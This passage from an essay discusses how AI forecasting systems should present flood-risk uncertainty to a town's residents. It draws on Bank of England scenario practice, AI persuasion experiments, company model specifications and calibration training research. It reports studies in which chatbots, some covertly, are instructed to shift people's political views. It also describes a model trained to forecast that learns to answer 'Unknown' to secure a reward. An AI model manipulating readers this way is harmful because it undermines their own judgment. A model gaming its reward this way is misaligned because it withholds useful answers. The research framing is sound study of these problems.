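Goodhart had once considered publishing an even number of scenarios with no central one, so that people would have to think for themselves, but predicted "a howl of rage". In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), who sits on the committee, reports that the reaction in April was mostly positive, but he was unhappy with the omission of a central case. He argued that a scenario is a departure from something, so the forecasters must have a central case in mind whether or not they publish it. He made the same point about the spread of risks around it: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". He warned that markets and commentators will fill the gap if the Bank doesn't state a central view.

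Taylor then published the missing forecast. It used the Bank's usual assumptions and lay between A and B. Scenario C was much further out, with energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what options traders expected. A reader who saw the three scenarios and took B as the central one would have been nearly right, but could easily have thought C was as likely as A. Taylor suggested adding guidance on probabilities, which is close to what Schneider had asked for 25 years earlier.

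Taylor also noticed that energy prices and knock-on effects both got worse from scenario A to B and from B to C, so readers couldn't tell how much damage each one did. Taylor then plotted all nine combinations of the three levels of each. The paths with different knock-on effects hardly separated in the first year, so a year of reassuring data would not have ruled out the worse knock-on effects.

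Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, complained in June that scenarios encouraged committee members to seek their own scenario at the expense of the collective view, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026). This is a real drawback for a committee that has to explain one decision to financial markets, but it seems good for a town meeting if residents favour different futures, provided they still talk to one another. Some former committee members still support scenarios, and told Central Banking in *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* that the approach suits such uncertain times.

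### Checking whether the scenarios cover the risks

Goodhart's objection that the choice of scenarios is ad hoc now has a partial answer. In July 2026 Brignone and colleagues at the Bank described a way to test a set of scenarios against a wider picture of the risks. It works like this:

1. Choose a reference distribution, meaning a probability curve for the outcome that doesn't come from the scenarios. For inflation a year ahead, the Bank's staff used a survey in which British firms gave probabilities.
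2. Turn each scenario into a curve of its own. Scenario B, for instance, becomes a spread of inflation rates around B's path.
3. Find the weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted mixture of the scenario curves match the reference as closely as possible.
4. Compare the mixture with the reference in the centre and on each side, to see which risks the scenarios miss.
5. Remove a scenario and repeat. If the match hardly changes, that scenario was adding little.

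Among the April scenarios, B got nearly two-thirds of the weight, C a third and A almost none. Together they covered 99% of the risks in each part of the reference, meaning that an inflation rate drawn at random from that part would look consistent with the weighted mixture of scenarios 99 times out of 100. Without C, coverage fell to 87–89%.

Brignone and colleagues conclude that all three scenarios were needed to represent the inflation risks. Their figures show that C was needed, but A's weight of almost zero suggests that the Bank could have dropped it and lost little. A may still have been useful because it described a different route to similar inflation. The test can't show whether it was, since it compares only the numbers and not the stories behind them.

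The weights show which mixture of scenarios best reproduces what firms expected in April, so they aren't quite probabilities either, and a different survey would give different weights. If the firms had all overlooked something, the scenarios could omit it too and still score 99%. The published comparisons also stop at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a town worried about rare floods would need to check beyond that range.

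Later that month the Bank restored a central projection, with a milder scenario and an adverse one on either side, chosen partly with this method. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put peak inflation in the adverse scenario at 4.5%. The committee judged that higher outcomes, such as Scenario C, were still possible but less likely. The Bank also brought back the fan charts. Their width is based only on past errors and the committee adds no skew, which removes much of what Bernanke had objected to.

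By November, gas futures prices had risen by about 65%, slightly more than the adverse scenario had assumed. In the central projection of the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), inflation reached about 5% in mid-2027, above the peak of the adverse scenario published a little over three months earlier. One surprise doesn't show that the July scenarios were badly chosen, and inflation may yet turn out lower. But anyone who had treated "adverse" as the upper limit, as many people treat the edge of a hurricane cone, would have prepared for less inflation than the Bank was projecting by November.

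### Three futures for the town

The council's forecast assumes that the defence is 320 cm high all the way along, as the records show. If the north end has sunk by 15 cm, the chance of water topping it before 2040 is about 47% with a slow rise in the sea and 73% with a fast one. Averaged over the two, that is 60%, the harbour master's own estimate. An AI forecaster could offer the residents these scenarios:

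> In the "slow sea" scenario, the sea rises at the lower of the published rates, the defence is as high as the records show, and there is a 25% chance that water tops it before 2040. In the "fast sea" scenario, the sea rises at the higher rate, the defence is the same height, and the chance is 50%. In the "low north end" scenario, the north end has sunk by 15 cm, the sea may rise at either rate, and the chance is 60%.

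This version assigns no probabilities to the three futures themselves, although each includes a chance of water topping the defence. Residents would probably argue about which future to prepare for, and whether any option does well in all three. Adding 20 cm along the whole defence would cut the chance of topping to 7% if the sea rises slowly and 21% if it rises quickly, but only to 31% if the north end is low, which is a good reason to measure the defence before adding to it.

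Leaving out the probabilities would still affect the vote. The swimmer, whose threshold is 45%, would oppose the wall in the first future and support it in the other two. If she took the middle figure, 50%, as the forecast, she would vote for the wall. If she gave all three futures equal weight, she would get 45%, exactly her threshold. She would then be assuming a one-in-three chance that the north end is low, without having decided that this was the right figure.

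Suppose the system instead gave weights of 40% to the slow sea, 40% to the fast sea and 20% to the low north end. The overall chance would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 42%. This answers Barwell's objection, because the weighted scenarios give an average. The accountant and the nurse would vote for the wall and the swimmer against it, as they would at 37.4%. People would argue instead about the weights, especially the 20%, which is based on one resident's report and no survey. Some people would ignore the scenarios and remember only the 42%.

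A third version avoids inventing that 20%. The system can say that slow and fast seas seem equally likely, decline to give a weight to the low north end, and state the weight at which somebody's vote would change:

> If the north end is sound, the overall chance is about 37%. We don't have enough evidence to say how likely the north end is to be low. For someone who would build the wall only if the overall chance were above 45%, it becomes worthwhile if the chance of a low north end is more than one in three.

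The one in three comes from solving 37.5% + 22.5% × w = 45%, where w is the chance that the north end is low. The swimmer now only has to judge whether the harbour master is more than one-third likely to be right, instead of estimating the chance of a flood, and she can ask about that at the meeting. The accountant and the nurse would support the wall either way, so they don't need to judge this. This version seems the best default when the evidence supports some weights but not others, although nobody has tested whether ordinary readers find it easier to use.

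### How the choice of scenarios steers the vote

An AI forecaster could change the swimmer's vote without changing any facts. Suppose it split the fast sea into two futures, one about melting ice and one about warming water, each with a 50% chance of topping. Someone who gave all four futures equal weight would put the overall chance at 46% and support the wall. If the system split the slow sea instead, the same person would get 40% and oppose it. With explicit weights, the split shouldn't matter, because the two halves share the weight of the original. Tetlock's findings on experts suggest that people will still give too much weight to a future that is split into more stories.

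Combining uncertainties can also mislead. If the system published only two scenarios, slow sea-level rise with a sound defence and fast rise with a low north end, residents would see 25% and 73%. They couldn't tell that the speed of the rise and the state of the north end matter about equally, each adding between 22 and 26 percentage points. Publishing all four combinations would show this. Taylor's nine paths were hard to read on one chart, but a system that answers questions can store the full grid and show whichever part a resident asks about.

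Scenario names can also mislead. "Adverse" sounds like a limit, "business as usual" sounds like a forecast, and "worst case" is wrong if someone can think of a worse one. Plain descriptions such as "fast sea" are safer. The order of the scenarios may also influence readers, so an online version could vary it from reader to reader.

Leaving out a future is the hardest kind of steering to notice, because residents can't object to a scenario they never see. The system should therefore publish the rule it used to choose its scenarios, along with the ones it rejected. A reasonable rule is to include any future that could change somebody's vote, then use the Bank's coverage test to look for gaps. The reference distribution may come from the same model as the scenarios and miss the same futures, so the council should also ask residents to suggest one before it prints the leaflet, and have the system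 work it out with the same care. Residents would have raised the low north end at this stage, since it appeared in none of the twenty runs.

A developer can partly answer Aikman's question about accountability by storing every scenario with its weight, its conditions and its conditional forecast. If surveyors later find that the north end is low, people can score the 60% forecast in 2040, but not the 25% and 50% forecasts, which were conditional on a sound defence.

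## Writing the full answer so that readers can argue with it

The council now has a rounded figure, a range, a confidence rating, a chart and three scenarios. If the AI forecaster lists them one after another, residents will have to work out how they fit together, and many will stop at the first number. A better answer starts with the forecast and its basis, then gives the assumptions behind it, the strongest arguments for a higher figure and for a lower one, what would change the forecast, and the choices the forecast doesn't settle.

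### What each part is for

FutureSearch gave Alexander a good commercial answer about halving respiratory infections by 2040, but it lacks some of these parts. It clearly states a forecast of 7%. One reason it gives for such a low figure is that the United States doesn't monitor colds well enough to prove that they had halved. Poor monitoring makes a confirmed "yes" less likely without making colds more common, so a reader who cares about colds needs a forecast of the infections themselves.

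The basis for the forecast is harder to find. The answer cites 212 sources, more than most people will check, and lists requirements that must all be met for success, but it gives no probability for any of them. Suppose there were four requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met once the earlier ones had been. The chance of success would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and a reader who was certain that one requirement would be met could double that estimate. If the system showed these steps, someone who knows about air filters could see how much their knowledge should change the forecast. The system should also name the two or three sources that affected the forecast most.

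One important assumption appears only near the end, in the statement that halving colds would be extremely hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Readers can't tell whether the 7% allows for such acceleration or rules it out. An assumption like this belongs beside the forecast, along with the figure that would apply if it were wrong.

The listed reasons explain why the figure isn't higher, but not why it isn't 1%. A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston suggests why a specific opposing case helps. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to stop them favouring the studies they agreed with. It worked better to tell them to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. An AI forecaster should therefore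 give a specific case on each side, with the figure each leads to, instead of reminding readers to keep an open mind.

Saying what would change the forecast gives residents something to ask for at the meeting. It also commits the forecaster in advance. If the forecaster has said that a sunken north end would raise the chance to 60%, people can check whether it makes that change once a survey shows that the north end has sunk.

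The last part separates the forecast from the decision. FutureSearch's system called halving colds "an extraordinarily high bar", which readers could mistake for a judgment on whether the project is worthwhile. But if the project cost $500m and was the only way to succeed, a 7% chance would justify the money as long as halving infections was worth more than about $7bn. People who accept the 7% can still disagree about whether halving infections is worth that much. The system did offer useful follow-up questions, such as how likely a 25% fall by 2035 is.

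### Asking for the reader's estimate first

An answer in this order still shows people the AI's figure before they have thought about the question. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think first. They had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its advice immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or click to see it. Taken together, these three obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice, though many still did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

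Asking people for their own judgment first can also make them reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's reading were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a reading first didn't make them slower.

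Neither experiment involved a public vote or a long-range forecast, but the same thing could happen in the town. Suppose the nurse guesses 10% for no particular reason, then reads "about 40%" and moves a third of the way towards it. The nurse is then exactly at the 20% threshold, undecided about a wall that a 40% chance would clearly justify. The harbour master's 60% is different because it is based on a reason.

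The system should therefore ask residents what they know before it asks them for a number. On the council's website, it could ask whether they know anything about the defence that the records might not show, and then invite an optional guess. After giving the forecast, it could ask what might explain any gap between the forecast and their guess. In a leaflet, the council can print the question on the front and the forecast inside.

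### What people lose when a machine makes the forecast

Harford argues that much of a forecast's value comes from making it. Someone who has a language model write an essay may get an excellent one, but misses the thinking involved in drafting and redrafting it. Scenario planning is similarly useful partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think through the future in a structured way. If the engineer, the harbour master and a few residents had spent an evening building the town's forecast, somebody would probably have mentioned the north end.

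The obvious reply is that few residents would have spent an evening estimating storm surges anyway. Without the AI, the council would probably have hired a consultant, and residents wouldn't have helped write that report either. If a machine can produce an accurate estimate for $160, residents can spend the meeting discussing what the beach is worth, who should pay and which streets to protect first.

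That reply is convincing about the arithmetic and the search for evidence, but it assumes that people already know which questions to ask. The essay *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that forecasting is good at answering questions and testing hypotheses, but that deciding what matters and which possibilities to consider is different work that comes first. The council went wrong at that stage when it asked about water but not about damage. People also discover what they value by thinking through what might happen to them.

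A town can keep most of the benefits of both an AI forecast and one residents make themselves by letting residents choose the outcomes, options and doubtful assumptions before the AI runs. Afterwards, the system should let them change an assumption, such as the height of the north end, and see how the forecast changes. They will learn less than they would from making the forecast themselves, but much more than from reading "about 40%".

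### Reasons also persuade

Giving reasons lets people check a forecast, but it also gives the AI more chances to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could change others' minds about ten British policy questions in text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters moved it by 9.7 points.

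The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, which cut its messages from about 294 words to 55 and its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

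The limits also changed the speed and length of the AI's responses, so the experiment doesn't prove that the number of claims was what persuaded people. It is still a good reason to distrust an answer that overwhelms readers with evidence. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a town that votes the same week.

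Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much weaker effects in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36. Measured as a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

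The hidden campaign had few chances to persuade people, because the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the topic mentioned. That is reassuring about chatbots in general, but less so about an AI forecaster, because a resident who asks about the sea wall has already raised the subject. Warning residents that the answer might influence them may not protect them. People in the openly persuasive conversations rated the chatbot as much more likely to be trying to persuade them than people in a neutral chat did, but they still changed their minds.

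In both studies the researchers told the AI to persuade, which nobody should tell a forecaster to do. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to the town's case. They asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it positively or gave a balanced account. The positive version left people 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A forecaster that gives reasons for only one side could have a similar effect, even if every reason is true.

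The answer should state how much each reason changes the forecast, which is the best protection against reasons that sound important but hardly matter. "The sea is rising faster than expected" sounds alarming whether it adds 1 point to the forecast or 20. If the answer gives the forecast with and without that reason, readers can ignore it when the difference is small. The system should also give only the few reasons that could change somebody's vote, and the developer should check them before publication, because readers mostly can't.

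### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Most AI forecasters use a general model from a large company, so the company's rules affect their answers. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The two that matter most here are honesty and supporting human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

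OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The February 2025 version already asked models not to steer users with an agenda, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists stating assumptions and expressing uncertainty among its guidelines. That version also ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and put a confident wrong answer last. The ranking works for questions of fact, but a flood doesn't prove a forecast of "about 40%" right or wrong.

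Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which it introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if that means contradicting official scientific or government bodies. They call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". On political subjects, they want Claude to give balanced information, present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and generally not volunteer its opinions.

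Askell and Carlsmith also consider Claude's effect on society, because a model that talks to so many people could make their views more alike. They don't object to people relying on AI as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust depends on how reliable the AI is. That condition is hard to meet for a fourteen-year forecast.

OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, whereas Anthropic's text discusses public debate in more detail. The difference could matter if the council asked the AI for a leaflet giving only the reasons to build. Askell and Carlsmith let Claude write a persuasive essay on request, since Claude and the person asking both know that it isn't Claude's own view. But residents would take the leaflet for an honest forecast, and Askell and Carlsmith also rule out creating false impressions through selective emphasis. OpenAI's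 short definitions of its values don't settle the case, because following the council's intent would conflict with respecting the residents' agency.

Those definitions and Anthropic's passages on honesty and independent thinking don't specify whether a model should use numbers or words, whether it should say what would change a forecast, or whether it should ask for the reader's estimate first. The forecaster's designer has to add those rules.

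### Two answers about the sea wall

Suppose a resident asks the chatbot on the council's website whether the town should build the wall. This answer would close the debate:

> The chance of a flood before 2040 is 37.4%. This figure combines twenty independent analyses by an AI system that matches the world's best human forecasters. The sea is rising, and the highest water level expected before 2040 is only 8 cm below the top of the present defence. A flood would cause £100m of damage, so the expected loss is £37.4m. The wall would cost £30m, so the evidence supports building it. All forecasts are uncertain, and unexpected events could affect the outcome.

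This one would leave it open:

> There is about a 40% chance that water will flow over the present defence at least once before 2040, and about a 60% chance that it won't. We have low confidence in this figure. It comes from one AI system, which used ninety years of tide measurements and several published estimates of sea-level rise. The system has no record of forecasting fourteen years ahead, and it assumed that the height in the town's records is correct. The best case for a higher figure is that the north end may have sunk, as one resident reports. If it is 15 cm lower than recorded, the chance is about 60%. The best case for a lower figure is that the sea may rise slowly, as in some published estimates, which would make the chance about 25%. A survey would show whether the north end has sunk. Better evidence on sea-level rise could move the figure to about 25% or 50%. Whether to build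 a wall also depends on what you value. If water over the defence would cause £100m of damage, and a £30m wall would prevent it, the wall is worthwhile when the chance is above 30%. If you would also lose a beach that you value at £15m, the chance has to be above 45%. If you leave out the beach but count £50m for harm to people, it only has to be above 20%. Raising the present defence by 20 cm would cut the chance to about 13%, but we don't have a cost for that yet. Do you know anything about the defence or the coast that this answer misses?

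The main differences are:

| | Answer that closes the debate | Answer that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Treats any water over the defence as a flood | Describes what the forecast covers |
| Figure | Exact to a decimal place | Rounded, with both outcomes and a confidence rating |
| Track record | Uses a short-range record to support a forecast for 2040 | Admits that there is no record at this range |
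| Reasons | All in favour of building | One in each direction, each with a figure |
| Values | The accountant's, as if everyone shared them | Three thresholds for readers to compare with their own |
| Options | The wall or nothing | Includes raising the present defence |
| Doubt | A caveat that fits any forecast | Two specific gaps in the evidence |

The closing answer misleads the swimmer because it never mentions that a person could accept the forecast and vote the other way. Its factual faults are small. "Flood" is loose, and "independent" is wrong for twenty runs of one model, but the rest is accurate or follows from the engineer's estimate. The recommendation is correct for the accountant.

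### How a careful answer can still fail

The open answer is roughly 270 words long, about three times the length of the other and close to the average length of the AI messages that beat the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. A tired reader may give up before reaching the thresholds, but cutting them would close down debate again. It is better to let the first paragraph stand alone in the leaflet or on the screen, with the rest overleaf or behind headings that residents can open.

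Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a similar idea on long answers from language models. Their system ranks the passages most worth checking and offers context and possible next steps for each. In a study of 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less tiring than only marking the model's confidence. The study was small and covered factual errors rather than forecasts. But in earlier interviews with 12 people, Mei and colleagues found that readers who knew little about a subject often doubted the whole text instead of any particular point. A resident who knows nothing about tides may react to "low confidence" in the same way unless the forecaster specifies which part of the answer is weak.

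Stock caveats have the opposite fault of being short and easy to ignore. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT identified news articles wrongly 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers. Newer models may do better, but adding more hedges wouldn't be enough. Across the five commercial models that Ulmer and colleagues examined, the match between cautious wording and actual mistakes ranged from perfect to reversed, with some models sounding surer when they were wrong.

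Human experts have a motive for vague caveats too. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Tetlock explains that well-known forecasters have little to gain from giving a number, because they lose status if they are wrong. A designer can catch most stock caveats by asking whether the same sentence would fit a forecast about a football match. For example, the system should delete "Unexpected events could affect the outcome", which would fit, and keep "We found no survey of the north end", which is specific to the question.

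The format can also cause false balance. A model that must always give the best case for both a higher and a lower figure will come up with something for each, however weak. It should be free to omit one, and the two cases needn't be equally long. When a forecast is 3%, the best case for a lower figure can reduce it by only 3 points, so a paragraph on each side would waste the reader's time and make the arguments look evenly matched.

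## Training a model to present uncertainty this way

A designer can put most of these rules in a prompt, but the model may have learned the opposite habits in training. Most chat models go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the chat model will learn to drop its hedges even when there is good reason to be unsure.

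### What preference training rewards

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports this bias. A reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, statements with a strengthening phrase 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The usual formula for the probability that people will prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. By that formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements means people should prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. Human raters were also biased against hedges, though they didn't favour strengthening phrases. "The present defence is adequate" would therefore tend to be preferred to both "certainly adequate" and "probably adequate". Preference-trained models used more strengtheners than hedges, while the versions without that training used more hedges.

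The problem also affects numerical confidence scores. When models stated a score with each answer, every reward model tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favoured high scores, some more than others.

Developers may have corrected some of this since 2024, but a later study found a different fault. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, then compared the choices of reward models with those of people. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The researchers suspect that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

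By penalising hedges and rewarding vagueness, preference training can push a model from hedged but specific sentences towards vague ones that contain no hedges. "The chance is probably above 30%" is hedged, but it is specific enough for the accountant to use. Residents would find nothing to argue about in "Coastal flooding depends on sea level, storms and the condition of defences", which has no hedge.

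### How often current models guess

Some leading models now rarely guess when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

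A model with a low guess rate can still make many mistakes. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gets 10 of the other 20 wrong, while another answers 20 correctly and gets 12 of the other 80 wrong. The second model's guess rate is 15%, compared with 50% for the first, but it gives more wrong answers. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest guess rates on the test, at 8%.

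The test covers facts, not forecasts, so it can't show which model would describe the town's flood risk best. The results are still worth checking before choosing a model, because a forecaster also has to report facts. A model that tends to guess might invent a survey of the north end instead of reporting that it found none.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The most direct way to train a forecaster is to have it forecast events and, once the outcomes are known, reward it with a proper scoring rule. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kind that received the highest reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date before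 it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability and received the negative of its Brier score as a reward. It saw the questions in date order, and only once each, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes.

The best version of the model also trained on 100,000 automatically written questions and took the median of seven answers. On 1,265 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's prices scored 0.151. Training also improved calibration, cutting the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 9 percentage points to 6.

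The training algorithm can distort the rewards from a proper scoring rule, so using such a rule does not guarantee well-calibrated forecasts. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. It gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although it had written in its reasoning that the chance was "almost zero".

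Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out why. After the division, the model no longer aims at the true probability of each outcome. It aims at that probability divided by how widely the scores of its sampled forecasts would vary if that outcome happened, rescaled so that the total is 1. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score and closely clustered forecasts, the result is simple:

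target odds = true odds × current odds

If the true chance of water topping the defence is 37.4%, the odds are 0.374/0.626, or 0.597. Training would push a model that already gives the correct 37.4% towards odds of 0.597², a chance of 26%, which is low enough for the accountant to change sides. Once the model reached 26%, the target would fall to 18%, and its forecasts would keep drifting towards zero. For an event with a true chance above 50%, they would drift towards certainty.

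Leaving out the division removes this distortion. When Turtel and colleagues did so, only 8% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They added penalties for gibberish, switching languages and missing explanations, which reduced these faults but did not eliminate them. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only the share of correct answers would have missed the problem.

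Ye and colleagues also trained the model to do its own research. It searched a dated news archive, read articles and forecast the same event on several dates. Because these questions can have many possible answers, the score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Giving every answer an equal chance scored 0.771. On 230 later events, training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When both versions were given the same articles, the trained model did better than the untrained one by about 0.06. Replacing the articles the untrained model had found with those the trained model had found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

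None of this training involves forecasts anywhere near fourteen years ahead. Forecasting on several dates instead of one helped most when the event was more than two weeks away, which is encouraging, but two weeks is still short. Long-range questions that have already resolved are a poor substitute because the model may have read about the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids that problem by training on open questions and rewarding the model once they resolve, but for the sea wall that would mean waiting until 2040.

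It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for comparing this kind of training with a correction applied afterwards, using the same model, data and computing power. If a simple correction works as well, small developers could skip the training.

### When the model also has to choose an answer

Some useful questions, such as which part of the defence will fail first, have no fixed list of outcomes. A model then has to suggest an answer and state how likely that answer is to be right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that rewarding only correct answers encourages overconfidence, because the stated probability doesn't affect the reward. On the town's yes-or-no question, forecasts of 37.4% and 1% would both count as "no" and get the same reward.

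Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave the model one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The reward must include correctness as well as the Brier score, because with the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

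They tested this on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 63.0% right, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 points on average. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and the gap fell to 3 points. On six other sets of questions, rewarding only correct answers widened the gap from the original model's 40 points to 46, while the new reward narrowed it to 21.

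A model can still learn to avoid committing to an answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used an equivalent reward to train a model on forecasting questions written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. About 40% of the time, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence, which was perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. The reward gave it little incentive to guess, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right earned only 0.1², or 0.01, more than the zero earned by "Unknown".

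Chandak and colleagues added a second point for being correct, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy improved, and calibration didn't suffer, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. A town would likewise want its forecaster to say "the north end, with a chance of about 10%" rather than "we can't say", which is easy to defend but doesn't tell people where to look.

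### Matching hedges to the model's own uncertainty

Other researchers train a model's wording instead of its numbers, which requires a measure of how confident a sentence sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5.

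Researchers compared how sure models sounded with how often they were right. When GPT-5-mini answered a set of hard factual questions, the average gap was 48 points. Telling it to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 34. The instruction helped less on two easier sets, cutting the gap from 25 points to 21 and from 29 to 23. Fine-tuning a smaller model on suitably hedged answers also narrowed the gap.

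The ratings make people look more consistent than they are, because Tao and colleagues kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 that were close to the average rating of their most careful participants. This removes careless answers, but also answers from people who sincerely read "probably" differently. A model trained to suit the remaining raters could still mislead many residents.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a related method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model to sound as decisive as its internal uncertainty justifies. The method made hedging better calibrated, but a model can be faithful to its own uncertainty and still be wrong. If a developer measures that uncertainty by how much repeated answers vary, and the model assumes in all twenty runs that the north end is sound, it will learn to state that assumption confidently.

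### Scoring what the reader takes away

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant training method for a public forecaster, which rewards a model based on the forecasts readers make after reading its text. The model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer, which is a proper scoring rule.

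This reward penalises misleading wording even if the model's own estimate is right. Suppose the chance of water topping the defence is 37.4% and the model calls this "unlikely". If a resident takes that to mean 10%, the model's expected reward is −0.93. If the model writes "about 40%" and the resident believes it, the expected reward rises to −0.66.

Band and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs from it, had another model merge them into a summary that gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared, and trained the original model to write like the summaries. They then trained it further using the reader-based reward. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so they used two small models instead, one to pick out the possible answers and the other to give each a probability. A penalty kept the writing model close to its earlier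 style, to stop it producing text that only the artificial readers would interpret correctly.

In tests, people's forecasts were better calibrated, and at least as accurate, when they read this model's text instead of text from a model trained only to be correct. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies. The idea doesn't depend on the particular model used, Llama 2 7B, which is now very old.

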